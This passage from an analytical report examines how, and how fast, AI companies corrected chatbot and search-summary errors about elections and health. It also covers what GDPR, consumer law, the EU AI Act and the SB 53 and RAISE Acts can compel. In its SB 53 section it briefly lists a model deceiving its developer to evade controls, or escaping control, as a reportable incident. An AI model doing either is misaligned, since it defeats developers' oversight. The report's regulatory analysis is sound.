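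Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and X told them to verify its answers. Neither precaution helped much, because subscribers posted the answer on other networks, where it reached millions of people, according to the letter the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State published. Correcting Grok could not change the copies on those networks.

Grok gave the false answer for ten days, until 31 July. The five secretaries of state wrote to Elon Musk, X's owner, on 5 August, too late to have caused the correction. Someone had probably complained before the correction. In a later press release, the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) accused X of delaying "even after it learned" that the information was false, but didn't say when X learned this. The ten days are counted from the first wrong answer, so the time from the first report to the correction was probably shorter.

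In their letter, the secretaries asked X to direct Grok users with questions about US elections to CanIVote.org, and noted that ChatGPT already did this. Officials from the other four states on Grok's list (Alabama, Indiana, Ohio and Texas) didn't sign. Fernando (2024), in *5 U.S. states push Elon Musk to fix Grok*, reported that X did not respond to a request for comment.

On 21 August, 16 days after the secretaries' letter, X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada told the Minnesota office that people asking election questions would now be directed to Vote.gov. News coverage followed on 26 August, so some accounts give that as the date of the change. The secretaries had asked for their own association's site, and Vote.gov belongs to the federal government, but they called both sites trustworthy and thanked X.

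The correction removed one false claim, while the redirect put a line recommending Vote.gov above Grok's answers to election questions without changing the answers. The redirect would probably have done little against the original error, since Vote.gov mainly helps people register and vote and has little about whether a party can still change its candidate. Fernando noted in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (2024) that the redirect also didn't seem to affect Grok's ability to make misleading election images.

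The secretaries did not say how X had corrected the claim. X may have changed what Grok retrieved or blocked the question. Grok, which searched recent posts and articles, might also have improved with little work by X, because by 31 July news sites had spent ten days explaining that the Democrats could replace Biden.

### Google's health summaries

The Guardian reported on 2 January 2026 that Google's AI summaries were giving dangerous health advice. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has the same date. Google had known about the two best-known examples since the previous summer.

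In March 2025, 70 health organisations met online to compare what they had seen in Google's summaries. Marie Curie, an end-of-life charity, and the Patient Information Forum (PIF), a British membership body for people who produce health information, hosted the meeting. PIF's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector* collects their examples, including one from the British Liver Trust, which objected to the summary for "What is the normal range for liver blood tests".

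The summary gave a range that was accurate only for adult men, and all four of its references came from the US or India, where standards differ from those in Britain. The charity warned that the figures could differ from what British doctors consider normal by up to a factor of ten. Even an accurate range would have needed an explanation, because some people with serious liver disease have normal results. A patient who took a normal result as an all-clear might skip a follow-up appointment.

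Pancreatic Cancer UK supplied the other example. Google's summary included advice that people with pancreatic cancer avoid high-fat foods, and it listed several. Many of these patients need those foods to keep their weight up, and those who lose too much may not be well enough for treatment.

The charities asked Google to suspend AI summaries on health topics in the UK until it had dealt with accuracy and safety. They also asked for an agreed way to verify trustworthy British sources, and wanted the most critical searches to lead to content approved by the National Health Service (NHS). According to Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*, the coalition presented its report to Google in July 2025 and sent it to the technology secretary and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

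The errors continued. The Patient Information Forum (PIF) surveyed 62 organisations between August and October, and nearly half had seen inaccuracies about their own subject in AI summaries (*Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews*, 2025). Nearly one in ten had evidence that an error had affected someone. PIF published its report in December, and the British Heart Foundation's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI summaries on search engines* urged people to look beyond the summaries. PIF then worked with the Guardian.

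By 11 January, the Guardian had reported that Google had removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed this two days later and found short extracts from ordinary search results in their place.

The correction took at most nine days from the Guardian's first article and between 164 and 194 days from the presentation in July, depending on which day the meeting was held. Google may have acted on other parts of the charities' report in the meantime, but it was still showing the liver summary when the journalists looked.

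### What Google changed and what it defended

Google removed the liver summaries only for the phrases that the Guardian had flagged, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). The British Liver Trust found that slightly different wording still brought up the same misleading figures. It is unknown how long this continued. Google says it doesn't comment on individual removals, so outsiders learn about a change only if they search again.

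A third example from the Guardian's report had a different outcome. Google's summary had listed the pap test as a way to detect vaginal cancer, when the test screens for cervical cancer. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* describes a repeat search that still produced a summary, which now made the distinction. Google may have corrected the error, but the better answer could also have been chance. The Patient Information Forum reported that the Eve Appeal, a gynaecological cancer charity that had called the original answer "completely wrong", had already found that repeating the same search produced different answers from different sources.

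Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice in the pancreatic cancer summary "completely incorrect". Google defended the summary, telling Tom's Guide that it accurately cited reputable sources, including Johns Hopkins University, and that the question of fatty foods was "nuanced depending on the patient's individual situation".

Google's argument has some force, since patients' diets vary and a reputable American page may well differ from British guidance. But the charity objected to a general instruction to people who are often losing weight. If the right diet depends on the patient, a summary that tells patients as a group to avoid fat is still wrong for many of them. This can happen even when the summary cites a good source, because it can leave out the conditions that made the source accurate.

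There is no sign that Google later changed its position. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reported that summaries on cancer and mental health stayed up after the liver summaries had gone. In August 2026, 13 months after the charities' presentation, Morgan's *AI, social media and misinformation* (2026) advised Pancreatic Cancer UK's readers on how to use AI safely. Morgan wrote that AI was getting better at using sources such as the NHS but could still give information that was wrong for British patients. She mentioned no correction by Google.

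Google also objected that many of the Guardian's examples were incomplete, which made them hard to assess. Newspaper screenshots often leave out part of an answer. Google would have had less basis for this objection if an authority had saved each answer in full, with its links.

### What followed the health removals

Google gave evidence to the House of Commons science and technology committee in March 2026, and the committee asked for more information about misinformation on Google's platforms. In its written reply of 28 April, Google (2026) cited its Gemini 3 model's scores on general tests as evidence of accuracy in AI search, including 72.1% on a set of factual questions called SimpleQA Verified. The letter did not mention the health summaries. Such a score is weak evidence that any particular answer is correct, because a model could score ten points higher and still give British patients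 the wrong range for a liver test.

The charities also complained early on about summaries on mental health. In the 2025 report, the charity Mind said someone with psychosis might search for a phrase such as "I'm being spied on" and could get a summary that treated the spying as a real possibility. Another summary recommended eating a single 500-calorie meal on some days, which is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

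Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reported in July that researchers had again found Google's AI search missing or mishandling signs of psychosis, disordered eating and suicidal thoughts. The researchers used their own test questions rather than Mind's examples, but the problem was still there a year later.

Mind responded to the Guardian's findings with a year-long inquiry into AI and mental health, which Patient Information Forum's *Mind charity launches first global inquiry into AI and mental health* describes as the first of its kind. The wider coalition gave up on dealing with Google alone, and on 2 November 2026, 115 health organisations published a letter to the British minister for AI. They asked the government to bring companies, regulators and charities together to agree minimum safety standards. Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns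 over AI-generated health information* lists their other requests. The charities had made several of them to Google 16 months earlier, including one for a scheme to verify British sources.

### A charity that corrected the answer itself

One of the 2025 complaints had already been resolved without any known action from Google. A summary had treated primary progressive and secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as if one followed the other. They are different diagnoses with very different treatments, so a patient who believed the summary might pursue the wrong treatment or give up on treatment altogether. The summary became correct after the MS Society published a page on its website that answered that exact question.

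This is the clearest case of an outside body getting a wrong answer replaced by the right one. It worked without a reporting channel or a newspaper because the summary depended on retrieval, and the new page matched the question better than whatever Google had found before. For a rule that chatbots often get wrong, an election office could likewise publish a page with the voter's question as its heading and the complete answer as its first sentence.

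The MS Society didn't recommend it as a general solution. The society had noticed the error only by chance and said charities with few resources couldn't keep finding and correcting mistakes this way. The report also gives no dates and no sign that anyone tried other wordings.

The search system also has to select the good page. Bupa, a health company, found that a dental practice had copied one of its articles word for word, and that Google's summary cited the copy. That did no harm because the text was identical. But a new page can introduce an error as well as correct one, as the small website behind ChatGPT's error about Burke County apparently did.

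### The 2026 midterms

Companies had much less time to respond to the tests before the midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit behind the October test of seven chatbots, published its results on 26 October, eight days before Election Day. Its researchers took their questions from Google's most common search suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 5.9% of the answers about how to vote could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude and Copilot accounted for three quarters of the clear errors.

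Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, according to McQue's report for NPR, the only claim of a repair among the replies to this test. Judging that claim would require knowing what Microsoft changed, on which day, and whether Copilot now correctly answered the questions it had failed. An improvement in the last week of October would have helped people who voted on 3 November, but not those who had already missed a registration deadline.

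Anthropic instead questioned the test, suggesting that some of Claude's safeguards had been inactive. OpenAI had added official voting information to ChatGPT six days before the nonprofit published. Earlier tests may have influenced that decision, but a nationwide data service takes more than a few days to arrange, so the addition was probably a planned product rather than a correction.

The Washington Post's review had a more immediate effect, since ChatGPT and Amazon's chatbot apparently began handling requests for voter guides differently. A chatbot that stops making guides can no longer list the wrong congressional district in them, but it may still give a voter the wrong district when asked directly.

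Some changes during the campaign followed no known complaint. Innovating for the Public Good found that in October the chatbots sharply reduced their use of social media, especially Instagram, as a source. Over the whole study, candidates' campaign websites supplied slightly fewer citations than social media, but that month they supplied about two and a half times as many. The companies may have been trying to improve their election answers, or they may equally have had commercial or technical reasons, such as losing access to the posts. An official who had reported an error in September and saw it disappear in October could easily have assumed that the report led to the correction.

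The nonprofit planned to keep collecting answers through Election Day, for a total of more than 300,000. Researchers could use data like that to test Microsoft's statement if Copilot was asked the same voting questions before and after the change.

### Complaints in Europe and Brazil

In 2023 the research groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Bing Chat, the forerunner of Copilot, about elections in Switzerland and in the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. About a third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates. The researchers told Microsoft about some of the problems, and the company said it would address them. A month later, in an early example of a proper retest, the researchers took another sample and found that little had changed.

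The Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands, published the results of its tests of four chatbots as voting guides on 21 October 2025, eight days before a general election. The chatbots recommended one of the same two parties in more than half of cases, whatever views the user gave. The authority warned voters not to rely on them and called on the companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice.

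Unlike a complaint about a deadline, that request involved no correct answer that could replace the wrong one, so a block was the natural thing to ask for. Because eight days is very little time to build and test a block, the warning to voters probably mattered more than the appeal to the companies.

In Britain, the Sky News report was the known trigger for ChatGPT's block on some election questions. No response times are available for Brazil because OpenAI redacted them from its public filing.

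### The BBC and Apple's news summaries

The BBC's complaint about Apple is easier to date than any of the election cases. In December 2024, a new iPhone feature that used AI to shorten notifications turned several BBC alerts into one false headline, which said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of a US health insurer, had shot himself. The BBC said on 13 December that it had complained to Apple. There was no need to argue about who was right, because a broadcaster is the authority on its own headlines.

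More false alerts followed, including one in early January that named the winner of the world darts championship before the final was played. Apple first responded publicly on 6 January 2025, promising an update that would make it clearer when AI had written a notification. The update would not have prevented the errors. On 16 January, 34 days after the BBC announced its complaint, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, and most users received the change later that month.

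Apple's fix covered much more than Google's removal of two searches. It stopped AI summaries of every publisher's headlines, which prevented any kind of error in them but also removed the accurate ones. Apple brought the feature back for news apps in September 2025 as an option, with a warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning. This brought back the risk of false headlines, but only for users who turned the feature on.

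The BBC and other broadcasters have less evidence that their joint study of AI assistants led to corrections, because it measured the general quality of answers and did not track whether particular errors were corrected. Answers had improved somewhat since the BBC's own study early in 2025, but AI companies were releasing better models all year and would probably have made some of that progress anyway. The EBU and its members then took the results to regulators and pressed the EU and national governments to enforce existing law.

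### New York City's own chatbot

New York City's experience suggests that an authority doesn't necessarily get errors corrected faster when it runs the chatbot itself. In October 2023 the city launched a chatbot on MyCity, its public services website, to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The city deployed the chatbot using a model it accessed through Microsoft's cloud service.

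The Markup, a nonprofit news site, reported on 29 March 2024 that New York City's chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. The chatbot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash, even though the city had banned shops from doing so in 2020. The city could have fined a business owner who followed that advice.

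Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged within days that some answers were wrong and said the city would fix them, but he kept the chatbot online and defended releasing it as a pilot. Reporters who tried it again that week still got false answers. The city strengthened its warnings, telling users not to treat the answers as legal advice, even though the service was built to explain legal duties.

In January 2026, 22 months after The Markup's report, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut the chatbot down, partly to save money. The city may have corrected many individual answers in between, but Mamdani still considered the chatbot unusable.

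Unlike every other complainant here, the city had written many of the rules, could read the chatbot's records, and could have switched it off in an afternoon. But owning the chatbot may even have slowed the correction, because withdrawing it would have meant admitting that one of the mayor's projects had failed. An error report can also get lost inside a large government as easily as one sent to a company, and the staff who ran the chatbot worked in the city's technology office while the staff who knew the rules on cash and tips worked elsewhere.

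### The cases compared

| Case | Time | Route | Repair | Errors that remained or returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, false ballot deadlines (2024) | 10 days from first wrong answer to correction | Probably private complaints; the public letter came later | False claim corrected by an unknown method | Copies stayed on social media; no known recurrence |
| Grok, link to official site (2024) | 16 days from letter to X's reply | Public letter from five secretaries of state | Link to Vote.gov above election answers | Answers could still be wrong |
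| Google, liver tests (2025–26) | 164 to 194 days from charities' report; at most 9 from the Guardian's article | Joint report, then the press | Summaries withdrawn for two searches | Reworded searches still produced them |
| Google, pap test (2026) | At most about two weeks from the Guardian's article | Press | Better answer in one repeat search | Unknown; answers varied between searches |
| Google, pancreatic cancer (2025–26) | No known correction after 13 months | Joint report, then the press | None; Google defended the answer | Not applicable |
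| Google, multiple sclerosis (by 2025) | Unknown | The charity's own web page | Right answer replaced the wrong one | Unknown |
| Copilot, US midterms (2026) | Unknown | Published test and press | Microsoft said it had improved the answers | Unknown |
| Bing Chat, German and Swiss elections (2023) | Little change after one month | Researchers told Microsoft | Microsoft promised improvements | Errors continued |
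| Chatbots as Dutch voting guides (2025) | Unknown; request came 8 days before the vote | Public warning by the data protection authority | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apple, false BBC headlines (2024–25) | 34 days from complaint to suspension | Complaint and press | All news summaries suspended | Feature returned after eight months, with a warning |
| MyCity, New York (2024–26) | 22 months from press report to planned closure | Press | Stronger warnings, then a decision to close | False answers continued after the first report |

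An average of the times in this table would be misleading, because they start from different events and several have no end. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance harms someone, no record of the harm exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. The most damaging errors may therefore be missing from the table.

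Readers can't use the table to rank the companies either. Google looks slow on liver tests partly because the charities recorded when they told the company about the problem. Without their report, the table would show the same case as a nine-day correction. X looks quick partly because nobody published the date of the first complaint.

Google removed the two summaries in the liver case within days of the press coverage, so technical difficulty doesn't explain most of the delay. Being right isn't enough to get an error corrected, and neither is being the government that made the rule. Press coverage came shortly before the change in several cases and probably helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of a good complaint because there is no comparable set of errors that officials reported without publicity.

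A group of election offices could collect much better evidence at little cost. They could find an error that several chatbots share, such as Arizona's old signature deadline, send every company the same report on the same day, and ask each product the same questions weekly until the answers were right. If they kept half their reports out of the press for the first month, they could also measure how publicity affects the time companies take to correct errors.

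## When the deployer does not act: what regulators can compel

When a company rejects an error report, whoever sent it usually cannot force a correction. Pancreatic Cancer UK, for example, could call Google's advice wrong but could not make Google change it. Depending on the law, some regulators can make an AI company correct a statement, suspend its service, warn its users or report an incident. But legislators mostly wrote these laws for other problems, and none gives an election office a direct way to get a wrong deadline corrected.

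The table lists the main laws. The GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway. SB 53 is California's law on advanced AI, and the RAISE Act is New York's.

| What the law can force | Main laws | Trigger | Time limit | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of a statement | GDPR, Articles 5 and 16 | Inaccurate data about an identifiable person | One month for the company to respond, or three for complex requests | The person concerned, or a nonprofit acting for them |
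| Suspension of the service | GDPR, Article 58 | A breach of data protection law | None; an urgent order can take effect at once | A data protection authority |
| A warning to users | Consumer protection law | Misleading consumers, for example about a product's reliability | Set case by case | A consumer regulator or a US state attorney general |
| An incident report | EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 73; SB 53; RAISE Act | Serious harm, which each law defines differently | 2 to 15 days in the EU, 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | The company, once it knows of the incident |

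### Correcting a statement about a person

Under the GDPR, a company must keep the personal data it uses accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is wrong. A person can demand a correction from the company and, if it refuses, complain to a data protection authority. The authority can order the correction and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

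The right covers only information about an identifiable person. A voter could use it if a chatbot falsely stated that she had a criminal conviction. Nobody can use it to correct a wrong registration deadline, because a deadline isn't information about a person.

In the best-known case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer had his hometown and number of sons right, so anyone who knew him would have recognised him. He complained to OpenAI and got a template reply.

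In March 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, took his case to the Norwegian data protection authority (noyb, 2025). It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data, and suggested a fine. By then ChatGPT could search the web, and noyb accepted that the chatbot was less likely to repeat the story.

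noyb had already complained to the Austrian authority in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. A summary by LexisNexis' *noyb lodges EU GDPR complaint with Austrian DSB against OpenAI* (2024) gives noyb's central claim, which is that OpenAI openly admits it cannot fix inaccurate details.

### Whether a company can correct one fact about one person

OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority that ChatGPT's model is not a database and that nobody can make a language model 100% accurate (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024). Without a database, there is no entry for Holmen that an employee could open and amend. Research on knowledge editing supports part of OpenAI's argument, since editing a single fact often fails to correct the answers to related questions and can disturb other answers.

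But OpenAI also told the authority that it corrects individual errors by training the model further where possible, and that where this fails, it filters the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. It is therefore fairer to say that OpenAI cannot reliably correct errors than that it cannot correct them. The GDPR requires only reasonable steps, and a company that can't reliably change a model's weights can still change what the product retrieves or displays.

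noyb goes further and argues that if a system can't produce accurate results about people, companies shouldn't use it to generate data about them. Taken literally, that would rule out almost any chatbot that answers questions about named people, including the many answers that are right. The Italian authority took a more practical position in 2023, when it told OpenAI to offer correction, or erasure if correction was technically impossible.

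Erasure works well for someone like Holmen. The public doesn't need ChatGPT to describe him, so erasure removes the harm with little loss of useful information. It works less well for public figures. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison for bribery. The filter prevented that claim, but it also stopped ChatGPT from giving correct information about anyone named Brian Hood, including information a voter would need to compare him with other candidates.

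OpenAI also relied on its warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong. In 2024, a taskforce of European data protection authorities found these warnings useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reported. Users are likely to believe the answers despite the warnings.

In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen raises a prior legal question, which is whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all. The article's answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. By that test Holmen's case looks strong, because ChatGPT presented the murders as news, with a date, a place and a prison sentence. The case would be much weaker if a user had asked for a crime story with Holmen as the villain. No regulator has yet settled the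 question in a published decision on ChatGPT.

### What the complaints have achieved

Both of noyb's complaints are now in Ireland. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cases that affect several countries. For OpenAI, that authority has been the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) since 15 February 2024.

noyb tried to avoid this in Holmen's case. It filed the complaint against OpenAI's American company alone, and argued that the Dublin office was mostly a sales operation with no real say over the model. A LinkedIn search had found only 22 people working there. The argument didn't keep the case in Norway. By the end of June 2025 the DPC was in charge, and in November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending.

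The Austrian complaint, which asks the company to correct a date of birth, is older. The Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that the case was not solely its responsibility, and the DPC passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the case as still pending after two years and five months.

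Another complaint against OpenAI, made in October 2023, was settled 19 months later, in May 2025. The dispute was about access to data and objecting to its use, not about correcting an answer. According to DPC (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had not found the person's email address in its training data, and promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training. The DPC asked the person whether they were satisfied and treated the complaint as resolved when they didn't respond.

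Canada's privacy regulators took about three years to investigate ChatGPT. Four of them published a joint report on 6 May 2026 that covered seven subjects, including accuracy, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026). They found that OpenAI had not adequately warned people about inaccurate answers. Until recently, OpenAI had also not assessed whether the personal information in ChatGPT's answers was accurate, according to Insurance Institute's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT probe finds* (2026).

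The investigators examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the report, published by the British Columbia regulator OIPC BC, describes its findings as still relevant to later products. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI promised to clarify within six months how users can contest the accuracy of ChatGPT's information. This improves the complaints process but doesn't correct any particular answer.

### Suspending the service

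Italy got results much faster by forcing ChatGPT offline there. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing both the bug and false statements about people in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI then blocked access from Italy.

On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions for lifting the order, seven of them due by the end of the month. According to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, one required OpenAI to provide a tool through which people could request correction or erasure. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met all seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day, 29 days after the order.

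However, OpenAI had not really met the condition on correction. It told the Garante that it was still researching the problem, and that in the meantime people could send an email or use its online form for objections and erasure. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists erasure of information that people considered inaccurate among the measures OpenAI offered. The regulator had asked for correction first, but it accepted removal even with the whole service blocked.

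The other changes were substantial, and OpenAI applied many of them across Europe. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI added a privacy notice, age checks and a way to opt out of training because the regulator's order forced it to.

The fine that followed achieved much less. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, including €5.68 million for running a public information campaign that the authority had not approved and considered inadequate. None of the fine was for inaccurate answers. The Garante called that problem far from resolved, but decided that the violation was continuing when OpenAI's Irish company took over in February 2024, so it sent the file to Ireland's data protection authority.

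Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that ended before the Irish company took over, but the court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not reached a final decision by then. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, as legal scholars quoted in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* also stress. The accuracy complaint that the Garante raised in March 2023 therefore still has no ruling, more than three and a half years later.

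The Rome judgment also makes a national suspension harder to repeat against a company with an EU base. Authorities outside the country where the company is based can still act alone in urgent cases, but their measures last at most three months. Companies without an EU base are more exposed to national action. In January 2025 the Garante restricted how the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek could process Italian users' data, according to Garante Privacy (2026), and Cross-Border Data Forum described that ban as ongoing in March 2026.

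An outside authority that wants a factual error corrected usually cannot threaten to suspend the system, though another regulator may be able to. Suspension requires a breach of data protection law, and a wrong registration deadline is not one. Like any block, suspension would also remove correct answers, so a regulator would need a much stronger reason than one wrong date.

### Requiring a warning

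Consumer protection law applies more widely because it doesn't require the false answer to be about a person. It usually bans traders from misleading consumers, including by leaving out something they need to know.

In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against DeepSeek. The only notice in DeepSeek's chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only". It appeared in English even when the conversation was in Italian, according to ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial intelligence*. The case was about the missing warning, so the AGCM didn't have to prove that any answer had misled anyone.

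The AGCM closed the case in December 2025 by accepting binding commitments from DeepSeek, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). The commitments, set out in GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, gave DeepSeek 90 days to put a permanent notice in Italian below the text box telling users to check its answers. They also required DeepSeek to show another banner inside conversations on sensitive subjects such as law, medicine and money, and to translate its terms into Italian. DeepSeek had 120 days to submit a compliance report, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

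The French company Mistral and NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots, made similar commitments. The AGCM did not find that any of the three companies had broken the law, according to its *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

These cases took months rather than years, but a voter can't learn the right date from a general warning. DeepSeek's technical commitments could help more. The company agreed to reduce invented answers by filtering its training data, training on specialised questions and answers, and prioritising authoritative sources when the chatbot looks things up. Prioritising those sources might well correct a wrong deadline. But the AGCM accepts that current technology can't prevent invented answers entirely, so a single wrong answer would not show that DeepSeek had broken its commitments.

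Italian regulators also disagreed about which law applied. The communications regulator declined to give an opinion on the DeepSeek case because it thought the chatbot might fall under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces itself. The AGCM disagreed, partly because web search is optional in DeepSeek. AFP's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that the European Commission has since brought ChatGPT under the Act's stricter rules. Services under those rules must assess and reduce risks to elections and public health. The Act also gives priority to reports of illegal content from approved "trusted flaggers", but a wrong deadline usually isn't illegal content, so even a trusted flagger couldn't use that route to demand a correction.

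In the United States, state attorneys general enforce similar laws against deceptive practices. In December 2025, about 40 of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning answers that flatter users or encourage false beliefs. They asked the companies to commit by mid-January 2026 to independent audits, published timelines for detecting and responding to such answers, and direct notice to users who had received harmful ones.

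An election office would want much the same for wrong deadlines, especially the notice to people who have already asked. But the letter concerned psychological harm, particularly to children. It is also not an order, so a company can ignore it and wait to see whether an attorney general investigates or sues. The US Constitution's protection of free speech also limits what officials can demand.

Attorneys general have a stronger case when a company has advertised its product's accuracy. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it measured accuracy. It is harder to accuse a company of this kind of deception if its chatbot constantly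 displays a warning that it makes mistakes, so the warnings that Italy obtained could help a company defend itself elsewhere.

### Requiring an incident report

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require companies to report certain incidents to the government. A report alerts officials, who can then ask what the company has done about the error, but it doesn't correct the error by itself.

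Article 73 of the AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, roughly those that companies sell for sensitive uses such as hiring, or build into regulated products such as medical devices. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
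- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Article 73 is the only one of these reporting rules that leads directly to a repair, because the provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

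Article 73 of the EU AI Act has little practical effect yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until those dates, Article 73 could require reports for hardly any systems.

Article 55 already applies. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, sets the deadline at 15 days for serious harm to health and 10 days for a death. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026.

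California and New York had much larger disasters in mind. SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The term covers four events:

- someone steals, accesses or alters a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
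- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

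New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's definitions, but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened. Either state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

### Testing two errors against the laws

Suppose a chatbot tells voters that registration closes a week later than it does, and 200 people miss their chance to vote. Suppose it also tells a patient to take methotrexate, an arthritis drug, every day instead of the usual once a week. A daily dose can kill, and this patient ends up in intensive care. The table shows how each law would treat the two errors if they happened where that law applies.

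| Law | Wrong voting deadline | Wrong drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to correction | No | No |
| Consumer protection | Possibly, if the company misled users about reliability | Possibly, with stronger evidence of harm |
| AI Act, Article 73 (once it has effect) | No | No for a general chatbot |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Doubtful | Yes, if the answer contributed to the harm |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No |

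Article 73 doesn't cover the chatbot's wrong registration deadline because an ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI intended to influence an election's outcome or how people vote, but a chatbot that answers a question about registration isn't intended to do either, even if its mistake changes who votes.

Under Article 55 the chatbot's purpose doesn't matter, but the error would have to count as a serious incident. It caused no death, injury or property damage, so the only possible ground is fundamental rights. EU law protects the right to vote in European and municipal elections. However, the definition requires a breach of a duty under EU law, and no EU law clearly obliges a chatbot company to state deadlines correctly. A regulator could argue that 200 lost votes should count, but a company could reasonably reply that the text doesn't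 cover them.

The wrong dose fits the definition of a serious incident much better, since the patient suffered serious harm and an indirect cause is enough. But Article 73 wouldn't apply to a general chatbot. It could apply to an app that its maker sells for calculating doses, but such an app would normally be a medical device, and Article 73 leaves harm to health from medical devices to the separate reporting rules for those products, which have similar time limits. Article 55 is therefore the AI Act's only route for the methotrexate answer.

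Neither error comes close to being a reportable incident under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Even if the methotrexate answer had killed 60 people, it would not have involved a weapon, a crime or a loss of control within the meaning of those laws. California must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, so an election office could use it to report the wrong deadline, but the developer would have no duty to report the error.

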